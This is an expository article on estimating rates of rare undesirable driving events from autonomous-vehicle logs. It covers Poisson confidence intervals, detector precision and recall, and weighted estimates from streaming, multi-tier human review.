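# Estimating rare-event rates from sampled, multi-tier human review of deployed AI system logs

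## Rare driving events, logs and rates per mile

Companies that run self-driving cars need to know how often their software does something undesirable, such as hitting another vehicle or holding up traffic. They measure this as the number of such events per million miles. The events are rare and scattered through very large recordings of driving, and people usually have time to check only a sample of the places where one may have happened. The statistical task is to estimate the rate from those checks and determine how far off the estimate could be.

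The published method for doing this comes almost entirely from statisticians at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit. *Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Terres, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how to estimate the rate, and an interval around it, while reviewers at successive levels of expertise are still partway through their work. *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives intervals for when the company deliberately samples more heavily where events are likely. Outsiders can check the mathematics in these papers, but they cannot check how well the assumptions fit Waymo's actual logs, because Chen, Zhou and colleagues withheld the metric in their real case study and rescaled its rates for confidentiality.

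### Logs and events of interest

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving, including steering, braking and watching the road. Waymo's system is what the engineering association SAE International calls Level 4, meaning that it needs no human driver within set operating conditions, such as a given area or type of road. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Waymo, 2020) lists lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar, cameras, inertial sensors and audio sensors among the system's equipment. The fifth-generation system has 29 cameras, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. A driving log records what these sensors picked up and what the vehicle did. Waymo's statisticians divide the log into run segments, short unbroken stretches of driving, for analysis.

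An event of interest is a defined undesirable behaviour of the deployed system. Terres and colleagues consider events ranging from collisions, which are very rare, to quirks such as needless slowing, which are more common. Good behaviour can be included by counting failures to do it, so "pulled over out of the travel lane" becomes "failed to pull over". Writing a definition that settles the borderline cases is a hard task in itself, which the 2023 paper does not cover.

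Measuring only crashes would be too narrow. In November 2026 Waymo issued a recall because its robotaxis could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving in them. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company said it had no reports of collisions or injuries from these events, so a count of collisions would have put their rate at zero. California's regulator had nonetheless barred the vehicles from the state's freeways.

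### Why the assessment comes before release

Every car in the fleet runs the same software version and has the same faults, whereas a careless human driver endangers only the people around one car. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the November recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

Updates meant to fix a problem also need checking. Under a December 2025 recall, Waymo changed its software to stop vehicles from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The US vehicle safety regulator has since opened a query into whether the change worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the fleet.

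So the company has to estimate how a version would behave before it has carried any members of the public. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, treat the decision to deploy as, at its core, an assessment of the risk that remains in a new deployment. Event rates are one input to that assessment.

Estimating those rates from test drives on public roads is slow. Chen and colleagues point out that if collecting enough miles takes *k* days and the results show a fault, engineers must fix it and then wait another *k* days to find out whether the fix worked. Meanwhile, several teams are changing interacting parts of the software, and brand-new software needs a safety operator in the car. Waymo therefore also tests new versions in simulation, using situations from old logs. By 2023 it had driven tens of millions of autonomous miles on real roads and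 tens of billions in simulation. Real miles carry little measurement error but may contain hardly any of the rarest events. Simulation can produce more of these events, but some of those counted may be artefacts of the simulator.

### Finding events in the logs

A rate per mile is simple to calculate when the events are clearly recorded. California requires companies to report disengagements, the moments in testing when a vehicle leaves autonomous mode because the system raised a warning or the test driver thought it unsafe to continue. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) gives about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles (100 per million) for both Waymo and Cruise, a competitor at the time.

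Causing a traffic jam leaves no such mark, so someone has to judge whether the car created the queue or merely joined it. In simulation, reviewers also have to judge whether the event is realistic. A simulated driver may stay stuck behind a stopped robotaxi that a real driver would have steered around, and reviewers should reject such an event. People can't review millions of miles this way, so detection software first flags candidate events, which are stretches of log that may contain an event of interest.

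A detector's recall is the share of true events that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged candidates that are true events. Suppose a detector flags 4,000 candidates in 2 million miles of driving, and 30 of them are true events. Its precision is 30/4,000, or 0.75%. Its recall is 100% if there were only 30 true events, but 75% if there were 40. Poor precision makes the estimated rate too high if nobody removes the false alarms (here 2,000 per million miles instead of 15), and poor recall makes it too low.

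A looser detector catches more true events but also raises more false alarms, and very few detectors do well on both measures. Waymo sets its software for very high recall, then has people in tiers of increasing expertise filter out the false alarms.

It is hard to verify that a detector is good enough to replace human reviewers, because errors on rare events barely affect its overall accuracy. If we divide those 2 million miles into 20 million stretches of a tenth of a mile, a detector that misses all 30 events is still right about more than 99.999% of the stretches. Measuring recall directly is also hard, because it requires finding a few missed events in a huge amount of uneventful driving. Terres and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming in their model that the detector has perfect recall and the reviewers make no mistakes. These are strong assumptions, and the intervals below depend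 on them too.

### Exposure

Exposure is the amount of use over which we count events, here miles driven. Dividing the number of events by millions of miles driven gives incidents per million miles (IPMM).

Counts without exposure can point the wrong way. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that US autonomous vehicles had about 9.4 incidents involving injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and about 5.4 in 2025, while the miles grew about 3.3-fold. Multiplied out, the number of incidents nearly doubled as the rate fell by over 40%. The school-bus incidents have the same gap. That most of them followed the update does not show that the rate failed to fall, because the fleet may have driven far more miles afterwards. (For a behaviour that the update should have ended, any later incidents are bad news, but they are not yet a rate.)

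The incident count and the mileage must also cover the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides 39 incidents by 23.4 million autonomous miles to get 1.67 incidents per million miles, but cautions that the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California. That mismatch by itself pushes the rate up. A company can match incidents to miles more easily in its own logs, because it knows exactly how many miles it searched.

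### The Poisson model

Suppose reviewers check every candidate from 1 million miles and confirm 10 events. If detection and review are perfect, the rate in those miles was exactly 10 IPMM. The company, though, wants to know the rate $\theta$ that the software would show over further driving of the same kind. The 10 events are evidence about $\theta$, but another million miles might have produced 7 or 14.

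To say how much such counts vary, cut $m$ million miles into a large number $n$ of short stretches, each with the same small chance $\theta m/n$ of containing an event, independently of the others. As $n$ grows, the number of events $X$ comes to follow a Poisson distribution with mean $\theta m$:

$$P(X = x) = \frac{e^{-\theta m}(\theta m)^x}{x!}$$

A Poisson count's variance equals its mean, so a count that averages 10 has a standard deviation of about 3.2. Even if the true rate is 10 IPMM, the chance of seeing exactly 10 events in a million miles is about 12.5%. Drug safety uses the same model. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends the Poisson distribution when the denominator is patient-years, which measure exposure as miles do, and the binomial when it is a number of patients.

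Risk can vary between roads under this model. Independent Poisson counts from different roads add up to another Poisson count, and $\theta$ is then the average over the mix of roads driven, so it may not hold for a different mix. Independence matters more, because when one cause produces several events, as when a stopped robotaxi traps four others from the same fleet behind it, counts vary more than the model allows and the intervals come out too narrow. Chen and colleagues rely on a suitable choice of run segments to keep events independent, and add that rarity helps, which seems right for isolated events but less so for jams.

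### The exact Poisson interval

A confidence interval is a range calculated from the data by a fixed procedure, designed so that the range contains the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of samples in which the range actually contains the true rate. If a procedure is designed for 90% coverage but achieves only 60%, using its intervals for a safety decision is worse than having none, because they make the rate look better known than it is.

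For a completely reviewed log the standard choice is the exact Poisson interval, which Chen and colleagues credit to a 1936 paper by F. Garwood. Write $\lambda$ for the expected count $\theta m$ and $k$ for the observed count. The lower limit $\lambda_L$ is the expected count at which $k$ or more events would turn up only 5% of the time, and the upper limit $\lambda_U$ is the one at which $k$ or fewer would turn up only 5% of the time:

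$$\sum_{x=k}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-\lambda_L}\lambda_L^x}{x!} = 0.05, \qquad \sum_{x=0}^{k} \frac{e^{-\lambda_U}\lambda_U^x}{x!} = 0.05$$

Dividing both limits by $m$ gives the limits for the rate. For 10 events in 1 million miles ($k = 10$, $m = 1$), the 90% interval is about 5.43 to 16.96 IPMM, which extends further above the estimate of 10 than below it.

The gamma distribution, a family of distributions for waiting times, gives the limits without trial and error. If events arrive at an average of one per unit of exposure, and $T_k$ is the exposure at which the $k$-th event arrives, then at least $k$ events occur by $\lambda$ exactly when $T_k \le \lambda$. Since $T_k$ has a gamma distribution with shape $k$ and scale 1, $\lambda_L$ is the value that $T_{10}$ falls below 5% of the time. Similarly, $\lambda_U$ is the value that $T_{11}$ falls below 95% of the time. The upper limit uses the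 eleventh event because the driving may have stopped just before an eleventh event would have occurred.

"Exact" means that coverage never drops below the stated level, though it can exceed that level because counts are whole numbers. If the expected count is 10, the 90% interval contains 10 whenever the observed count is from 5 to 15, which happens 92.2% of the time.

| Confirmed events in 1 million miles | Exact 90% interval (IPMM) |
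|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.05 to 4.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 to 10.5 |
| 10 | 5.4 to 17.0 |
| 100 | 84 to 118 |

The interval narrows, relative to the estimate, as the number of events grows. *Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval*, a paper on neurological disease, notes that two studies with the same crude rate get different intervals if their follow-up times differ. Similarly, 100 events in 10 million miles also make 10 IPMM, but the interval shrinks to 8.4 to 11.8. Waymo seldom has that many events in the classes of most practical importance, which Terres and colleagues say yield fewer than 5 to 10.

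### Zero events and the rule of three

When reviewers check everything and confirm nothing, the estimated rate is zero, which nobody should believe. An upper bound is more useful. Under the Poisson model the chance of no events in $m$ million miles is $e^{-\theta m}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$e^{-\theta m} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{m} = \frac{2.996}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

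This is the rule of three. No events in 1 million miles gives an upper bound of 3 IPMM, and no events in 2 million gives 1.5. The bound is one-sided, with all 5% in one tail, so it equals the upper limit of a two-sided 90% interval. A two-sided 95% interval would need about 3.7 instead of 3.

In medicine, the rule of three is applied to patients instead of miles. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact upper limit on the probability of a side effect that none of $n$ patients suffers as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. For 100 patients that is 2.95%, against 3% from the rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule as a regulatory requirement for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, and warns that it can suggest a higher frequency than the true one. The same problem arises in driving,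 where zero events in 10,000 miles gives a bound of 300 IPMM. That bound reflects how few miles were driven and gives almost no information about the software.

The rule also assumes that reviewers would have found an event if one had occurred. If the detector misses half of all events, 2 million miles without a confirmed event support a bound of 3 IPMM, the same as 1 million miles with a perfect detector.

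## How candidate events are found and passed up through tiers of reviewers

To find out whether a new software version would cause traffic jams, Waymo takes logged situations, such as a car stopping in a traffic lane to let out a passenger, and replays them in simulation with the new version driving. Detection software flags a stretch of log as a candidate event if it finds signs of trouble, such as nearby vehicles moving more slowly than expected. A person then reviews the candidate. In the procedure Chen and colleagues describe, it counts as a true event only if the car made the congestion worse and measurably delayed other road users. The reviewer also records how long the delay lasted, so that the company can report separate rates for short and long jams.

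This review is slow compared with simulation but much faster than collecting new miles on the road. Reviewers' time limits how many candidates the company can check, so it matters a great deal which stretches the detector sends them.

### How detectors pick out candidates

The simplest detectors apply hand-written rules to labels that other software has produced, such as the position and speed of each vehicle. *Rekall* (Fu, Crichton and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool for writing such rules. A major self-driving company, unnamed in the paper, used it to search its logs for traffic lights that seemed to change in quick succession, and sent the matching images to human labellers. Some matches were ordinary changes from green to yellow to red. Others could be flashing warning lights, or failures of the car's software to recognise the colour.

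Newer detectors add multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which presents a Waymo dataset of unusual driving situations, combined these models with rules to search millions of miles of logs. *nuReasoning* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to score 30-second clips from 1 (routine driving) to 10 (extremely rare events, such as an imminent collision).

A detector that is good at collecting interesting clips may be unsuitable for estimating rates. In *nuReasoning* an unusual object counts only if it makes the car change its behaviour, so a car that drives past a stopped school bus without slowing could get a low score. The clips also come only from the front camera, which would not show a queue forming behind the car.

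Flagging whatever looks unusual doesn't solve the problem either. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026) tested the hypothesis that the clips a video model predicts badly are the ones worth reviewing. The score looked strong on clips from a mixture of datasets, but it separated clips by dataset, not by whether they needed review.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when events are rare. Let $p$ be the share of stretches that contain an event, $r$ the detector's recall and $f$ the share of uneventful stretches that it wrongly flags. Then

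$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose again that 2 million miles, cut into 20 million stretches, contain 30 events. A detector that catches all 30 and wrongly flags one in 5,000 uneventful stretches would raise about 4,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be true. For half of its flags to be true, it could wrongly flag only about one uneventful stretch in 670,000. If the events were 100 times as common, 43% of the original detector's flags would be true.

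Detectors also raise many false alarms for ordinary manoeuvres. For *DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset of everyday driving, people watched all 36,488 software-flagged lane changes that had watchable video and found that only 61.2% were real.

A company could raise precision by making the detector stricter. Suppose a stricter setting flags 400 candidates instead of 4,000 but loses 6 of the 30 events. Precision rises from 0.75% to 6% and reviewers have a tenth of the work, but nobody will see the 6 lost events. Waymo favours recall because a false alarm only takes up some of a reviewer's time.

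### What people have to judge

Reviewers have to check that a simulated scene is realistic and decide whether the car caused the jam, which means judging what the traffic would have done without it. The self-driving truck company Aurora has a similar difficulty with hard braking, which is easy to detect but counts as a success if it prevented a crash. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that hard braking may be the right response to a surprise.

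AI models may take over some of this work, but how well they do depends heavily on the type of event. In a test for *DriveDNA*, Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen3-VL recognised 98% of the stretches in which the car was following another, but only 9% of decelerations and 1% of lane changes. The 98% overstates the model's ability, because it also labelled most of the events it got wrong as car-following. A single frame can show that one car is behind another, whereas a lane change only becomes visible over several. Stronger models may do much better.

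### The three tiers

Terres and colleagues describe three tiers of human reviewers. Tier 1 rejects the clear false positives and escalates everything else, including ambiguous cases. Tier 2 has more expertise and rejects more of the false positives. Tier 3 makes the final decision. Each tier may be a single reviewer or several who reach a consensus.

In the traffic-jam case, Tier 1 reviewers might reject a candidate in which traffic in every lane had stopped before the car arrived. Tier 2 reviewers might notice that a simulated driver had waited behind the car for no good reason. That would leave Tier 3 reviewers with the hard cases, such as a car that stopped for two minutes in a queue that was already moving slowly.

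The tiers are meant to save the experts' time. In the running example, Tier 1 reviews 2,000 candidates, while the two higher tiers together review only 174.

Rejecting a candidate is more serious than escalating it because Tier 2 can still reject a false alarm that Tier 1 escalates, but nobody looks again at a true event that Tier 1 rejects. Reviewers should therefore reject only candidates they are sure are not true events. The consensus rule also matters, because a tier keeps more true events if any one of three reviewers can escalate a candidate than if all three must agree. Terres and colleagues do not specify a consensus rule, and they assume in their estimates that no tier rejects a true event.

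### What companies disclose about their reviewers

Other companies also have people review logged events, though often to find faults rather than to estimate rates. Aurora's *Online to Offline* (2020) describes this process in unusual detail. Vehicle operators noted their disengagements and flagged anything interesting or uncommon. A triage team then watched the footage, confirmed what had happened and made an initial diagnosis. Aurora created 50 new simulations from one case in which the vehicle had hesitated to steer around a car that suddenly pulled over to park.

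Aurora wrote that such events "aren't valuable as a measure of progress". That seems right for this process, since a rate based on the flags would depend on what the operators found interesting. According to Aurora's safety report, software was detecting many of these scenes automatically by 2025.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, replays fleet logs through new software, uses machine learning to favour rare and safety-critical events, and predicts the number of miles per collision, injury and fatality, according to its CleanTechnica article *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026). The article does not mention anyone checking the candidate events, but Zoox's job advertisement *AV Safety Triage Analyst* (2025) describes an analyst who helps assess how events affect safety and links onshore and offshore triage teams. Publishing the framework lets outsiders scrutinise it, but Axios' *How Zoox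 decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) cautions that the framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

Waymo's job advertisements contain more detail about its review operation than its statistical papers do. Waymo has advertised for someone to break its safety triage work into parts and automate them, preferably with experience of offshore teams. Its *Software Quality Operations Specialist, Safety Evaluation* advertisement mentions daily vendor workflows and quality checks on human and AI output. This suggests that outside contractors do at least some of the reviewing and that AI models already help. Zoox also wants staff who can use AI tools to review more events, according to its *AV Safety Software Engineer* advertisement. The rate calculation is the same whether a tier consists of people or a model, provided that the tier keeps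 the true events.

Much less is public about the reviewers. For an entry-level triage analyst, Aurora preferred a technical degree and at least a year's experience with autonomous vehicles or robots, and offered 72,000 to 108,000 US dollars a year. Terres and colleagues say that reviewers often need detailed instructions and rigorous training, especially for the most nuanced events, but they do not describe the training at Waymo, the number of reviewers, or the agreement rate (how often two people independently reach the same verdict on the same candidate). Aurora's 2020 account also omits these details.

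Researchers who publish driving datasets tend to disclose more. *DriveDNA* had five annotators. For *SearchAD* (2026), a collection of rare objects in driving images, at least two people reviewed each image. The researchers required more than 98% labelling accuracy and checked a random 10% of each batch. If Waymo published similar figures, outsiders would still need to know how many of the true events its reviewers keep, because overall accuracy is as uninformative about reviewers as it is about detectors when events are rare.

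Public scrutiny has so far focused on remote assistants, who help self-driving cars through confusing situations during live trips, and not on the people who review logs afterwards. In February 2026, US Senator Markey's office sent 14 questions about remote assistants to seven self-driving companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Aurora.

### Complete and partial review

In complete review, people check every candidate, which can take a long time. The *SearchAD* annotators inspected every image without using software to preselect any, and averaged more than a minute per image. The project took eight months.

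In partial review, people check only a random sample of candidates. *DriveDNA* used both full and partial review. Annotators watched every possible lane change but checked only 1,000 random examples of each of five other kinds of event. A sample is often enough because a company can usually tolerate some uncertainty in the rate, and can reduce that uncertainty by reviewing more candidates.

The sample has to be random so that the reviewed candidates can stand for the rest. If reviewers start with the most alarming clips, they will confirm a larger share of them than they would of the whole pile, and the estimated rate will be too high. (A company can deliberately review likely events more often, but then it has to correct for this with weights.)

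### Batched and streaming review

Under a batched process, every candidate that Tier 1 reviews gets a final verdict before anyone calculates a rate. Suppose Tier 1 reviews a random 2,000 of the 4,000 candidates, the higher tiers finish reviewing everything it escalates, and 15 events are confirmed. The company can then calculate the rate as if one expert had reviewed all 2,000 candidates.

Under a streaming process, the company takes a snapshot while some candidates are still between tiers. For example, Tier 1 may have escalated a candidate that nobody at Tier 2 has looked at yet. The calculation must then account for how much each tier has reviewed.

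Waymo often needs streaming figures because its managers base decisions on the rates and want them as soon as possible after the driving. Terres and colleagues give the example of checking the results after reviewers have finished only 10% of the candidates. If a new version is clearly worse than the last, engineers can start on a fix without waiting for the other 90%. An early figure will be less certain than the final one, but it should still be unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. It can become biased if managers keep checking and stop the review as soon as the rate looks good, because they will tend to stop when the rate happens to be low.

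Streaming also makes it harder to keep the sample random. The model that Terres and colleagues use treats the candidates a tier has finished as a random sample of those sent to it. But reviewers may dismiss an obvious false alarm in seconds and hold a difficult case for a second opinion. The finished candidates at any moment would then include too many obvious false alarms, and the estimated rate would be too low. A company could avoid this by handing out candidates in small random batches and counting a batch only after reviewers have finished all of it.

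Terres and colleagues also simplify the model by assuming that the full set of candidates exists before the review begins. In practice, new driving and new simulations keep adding candidates during the review.

### Where the 4,000 candidates stand

The running example is a snapshot of a streaming, partial review. The detector has flagged 4,000 candidates in 2 million miles, a count that Terres and colleagues write as $e_0$. Tier $t$ reviews $n_t$ of the candidates waiting for it and passes $e_t$ of those reviewed, meaning it escalates them or, at Tier 3, confirms them.

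| Tier | Waiting ($e_{t-1}$) | Reviewed ($n_t$) | Rejected ($n_t - e_t$) | Escalated or confirmed ($e_t$) | Not yet reviewed ($e_{t-1} - n_t$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 | 150 | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| 3 | 30 | 24 | 18 | 6 | 6 |

The reviewers have rejected 1,838 candidates and confirmed 6. The other 2,156, more than half of the total, are undecided. Of these, 2,000 have only been flagged by the detector, 150 have passed only Tier 1, and 6 have passed both Tier 1 and Tier 2. The 6 that have passed both tiers are much more likely to be true events than a newly flagged candidate, since Tier 3 reviewers confirmed a quarter of the candidates they reviewed.

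The sampling fraction is 50% at Tiers 1 and 2 and 80% at Tier 3. It makes sense to review a larger share at the top, where candidates are few and each has a good chance of being true. In two of their simulations, Terres and colleagues raise Tier 3's share to between 95% and 99%, while Tier 1's share rises from 10% to 100% to imitate a review in progress.

The 6 confirmed events alone give a rate of 3 IPMM, but the true rate could be as high as 1,081 IPMM if all 2,156 undecided candidates are real events. The counts alone cannot rule out any rate in between. Random sampling narrows the range because the company can treat the candidates reviewed at each tier as typical of those still waiting there.

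## Estimating the rate from the counts at each tier

If every tier reviewed a random sample, the company can work backwards from the 6 confirmed events to the number of true events among all 4,000 candidates. Tier 3 reviewers checked 24 of the 30 candidates waiting for them, so the 30 contained about 6 × 30/24 = 7.5 true events. Those 30 came out of the 150 candidates that Tier 2 had reviewed, which were half of the 300 that Tier 1 had escalated, so the 300 contained about 15 true events. Tier 1 in turn had reviewed only half of the original pile, which brings the total to about 30:

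$$6 \times \frac{30}{24} \times \frac{300}{150} \times \frac{4{,}000}{2{,}000} = 6 \times 1.25 \times 2 \times 2 = 30$$

Thirty events in 2 million miles is 15 IPMM.

The same steps work for any number of tiers $T$. With $e_0$ candidates flagged, $n_t$ reviewed and $e_t$ passed at Tier $t$, and $m$ million miles driven, the estimate, written with a hat to distinguish it from the true rate $\theta$, is

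$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{m}\; e_T \cdot \frac{e_{T-1}}{n_T} \cdots \frac{e_0}{n_1} = \frac{e_0\, e_1 \cdots e_T}{m\; n_1 n_2 \cdots n_T}$$

Terres and colleagues derive this estimator. In the running example, the sampling fractions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so a true event had a 20% chance of getting through all three tiers by the snapshot. Each confirmed event therefore has a weight of 5 and adds 2.5 IPMM to the estimate.

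Survey statisticians have used this kind of weighting since at least 1952, when Horvitz and Thompson published the estimator that Chen and colleagues use. Chen and colleagues weight by review probabilities set in advance, while Terres and colleagues weight by the share of its candidates that each tier actually reviewed. If a tier was supposed to review half of its candidates but reviewed only 40%, Terres and colleagues use 40%.

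We can also get the estimate by multiplying the pass rates. Tier 1 passed 15% of what it reviewed, Tier 2 passed 20% and Tier 3 passed 25%. The product is 0.75%, the estimated share of candidates that are true events, and 0.75% of 4,000 is again 30.

### Shortcuts that give the wrong rate

The estimate of 3 IPMM counts only confirmed events, which assumes that all 2,156 undecided candidates are false alarms. It also rises as the review goes on, even though the driving hasn't changed. If the company compared a new software version whose review had just begun with an old version whose review was complete, the new one would look better because reviewers had checked a smaller share of its candidates.

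Correcting only for Tier 1's sampling gives 6 × 2 = 12 events, or 6 IPMM. That would be right for a batched process, but in this streaming snapshot 156 of the candidates that Tier 1 escalated are still undecided. About 5% of the 150 waiting at Tier 2 should be true (20% of 25%), as should about 25% of the 6 waiting at Tier 3, which adds 7.5 + 1.5 = 9 events. Adding these to the 6 confirmed events and doubling the total gives 30.

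A subtler mistake is to use only the candidates with final verdicts. Of these 1,844 candidates, 6 are true events, or about 0.33%, and applying that share to all 4,000 candidates gives 13 events, or 6.5 IPMM. The 1,844 are not a random sample of the 4,000, because the review process gives an obvious false alarm its final verdict after one review but requires three reviews for a true event. Buchardt, Furrer and Sandqvist (2023), in *Estimation for multistate models subject to reporting delays and incomplete event adjudication*, warn of a similar bias in disability insurance, where using only completed decisions can mislead if claims decided quickly are more or less likely to succeed than those decided slowly.

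### How many candidates each tier would reject

Stopping the formula after Tier $t$ estimates how many of the original candidates would pass the first $t$ tiers under complete review. The estimates are 4,000 × 300/2,000 = 600 after Tier 1, 600 × 30/150 = 120 after Tier 2 and 120 × 6/24 = 30 after Tier 3. Subtracting each number from the one before, starting with 4,000 − 600, estimates how many candidates each tier would reject.

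| Final label under complete review | Notation | Seen so far | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected by Tier 1 | $x_0$ | 1,700 | 3,400 |
| Rejected by Tier 2 | $x_1$ | 120 | 480 |
| Rejected by Tier 3 | $x_2$ | 18 | 90 |
| True event | $x_3$ | 6 | 30 |
| All candidates | $e_0$ | 1,844 | 4,000 |

To finish the review, Tier 1 would have to review 2,000 more candidates, Tier 2 about 450 more and Tier 3 about 96 more. The company can use these numbers to predict where the review will stall, such as at Tier 1 if it is short of Tier 1 reviewers but has experts to spare.

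### The statistical model

Terres and colleagues suppose that each candidate has a fixed final label, namely the verdict it would get if every tier reviewed it in turn. They model the number of candidates with each label as an independent Poisson count:

$$x_t \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_t m), \qquad t = 0, 1, \dots, T$$

The top rate $\lambda_T$ is the event rate $\theta$. (The subscripts are one lower than the tier numbers, so $x_0$ counts the candidates that Tier 1 would reject.) Under partial review, we observe only the total of the separate counts, $e_0$.

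It may seem odd that the number of true events should be independent of the number of false alarms when both come from the same driving. But independence follows if the total number of candidates $N$ is Poisson with mean $\Lambda$ and each candidate separately has probability $f_k$ of carrying label $k$. The proof uses the generating function, an average that encodes the whole joint distribution of the counts:

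$$E\Big[\prod_k s_k^{x_k}\Big] = E\Big[\Big(\sum_k f_k s_k\Big)^N\Big] = e^{\Lambda\left(\sum_k f_k s_k - 1\right)} = \prod_k e^{\Lambda f_k (s_k - 1)}$$

The last step holds because the $f_k$ sum to 1. Each factor on the right is the generating function of a Poisson count with mean $\Lambda f_k$, and a joint generating function splits into such a product only when the counts are independent. Chen and colleagues prove this for events grouped by weight, and the algebra is the same for candidates grouped by label.

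The assumption can fail in real driving. Heavy rain, for example, might produce more false alarms and more true events at the same time. This affects the confidence interval but does not bias the estimate.

The model also has to describe the sampling. Each candidate waiting at Tier $t$ has the same chance $\pi_t$ of review, except that the tier must review at least one if any are waiting. Without that exception, the formula could give 0/0. For example, if Tier 3 had not yet reviewed any of its 30 candidates, the counts would give no information about how many of them were true, and the company would have to wait for reviews.

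### Why the estimate is right on average

Let $y_t$ be the number of true events among the $e_t$ candidates that Tier $t$ passed on. Then $y_0$ is the number of true events in the whole pile, which nobody knows, and $y_3 = e_3$ is the number confirmed. A random sample contains, on average, its proportional share of the true events:

$$E[\,y_t \mid y_{t-1}, e_{t-1}, n_t\,] = y_{t-1}\,\frac{n_t}{e_{t-1}}$$

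Now average the estimate over one tier's random draw at a time, starting at the top. Holding the results of Tiers 1 and 2 and the sample size $n_3$ fixed,

$$E\left[\frac{e_0 e_1 e_2\, y_3}{n_1 n_2 n_3}\right] = \frac{e_0 e_1 e_2}{n_1 n_2 n_3}\cdot y_2\,\frac{n_3}{e_2} = \frac{e_0 e_1\, y_2}{n_1 n_2}$$

Tier 3's sampling has cancelled out. Averaging over Tier 2's draw in the same way leaves $e_0 y_1 / n_1$, and averaging over Tier 1's draw leaves $y_0$. Since $y_0$ averages $\theta m$ over repeated driving, dividing by $m$ gives $\theta$.

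This argument requires random draws and correct verdicts. Wrong verdicts bias the estimate however well the company samples. The counts don't have to be Poisson, because the last step uses only the average of $y_0$, so the estimate stays unbiased even when events come in clusters. The number of candidates a tier reviews can also depend on how many are waiting, as long as it doesn't depend on which of them are true.

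An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one snapshot. If Tier 3 had confirmed 7 events instead of 6, the estimate would have been 17.5 IPMM.

### Why it is the maximum likelihood estimate

The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of rates that makes the observed counts most probable. It is awkward to compute directly because the probability of the counts is a sum over every possible labelling of the undecided candidates, so Terres and colleagues use the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. EM starts with a guess at the rates, uses it to fill in the expected labels of the undecided candidates, re-estimates the rates as though those labels were real, and repeats.

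They write out the proof for two tiers. To follow it with numbers, pretend that the process ends at Tier 2, so that the 30 candidates it passed are confirmed events. Treat the whole 2 million miles as one unit of exposure, so that $\lambda_0$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the expected numbers of Tier 1 rejections, Tier 2 rejections and true events. EM stops changing when

$$\lambda_0 = (n_1 - e_1) + (e_0 - n_1)\frac{\lambda_0}{\lambda_0+\lambda_1+\lambda_2}$$

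$$\lambda_1 = (n_2 - e_2) + (e_1 - n_2)\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2} + (e_0 - n_1)\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0+\lambda_1+\lambda_2}$$

$$\lambda_2 = e_2 + (e_1 - n_2)\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2} + (e_0 - n_1)\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_0+\lambda_1+\lambda_2}$$

The third equation adds the confirmed events, the expected true events among candidates waiting at Tier 2, and the expected true events among unreviewed candidates. A candidate at Tier 2 has already passed Tier 1, so its probability of being a true event does not depend on $\lambda_0$.

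Adding all three equations gives $\lambda_0+\lambda_1+\lambda_2 = e_0 = 4{,}000$. Adding just the last two gives

$$\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = 300 + 2{,}000 \times \frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{4{,}000}$$

so $\lambda_1+\lambda_2 = 600$. With both sums known, the third equation becomes

$$\lambda_2 = 30 + \frac{150}{600}\lambda_2 + \frac{2{,}000}{4{,}000}\lambda_2 = 30 + 0.75\,\lambda_2$$

and $\lambda_2 = 120$. In symbols this is $e_0 e_1 e_2 / (n_1 n_2)$, the same formula as before. A round of EM never makes the observed counts less probable, and these equations have only one solution, so the solution is the maximum.

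With plentiful data, maximum likelihood estimates are about as precise as any estimate can be. That is a good reason to prefer this formula for common events, but it gives little assurance of precision when only 6 events have been confirmed.

### When nothing is escalated

If a tier rejects every candidate it reviews, no candidates reach the tiers above it and the estimate is zero, even if most candidates are still unreviewed. For example, if Tier 2 had rejected all 150 candidates it reviewed, the estimate would have been 0 IPMM with 2,150 candidates still undecided.

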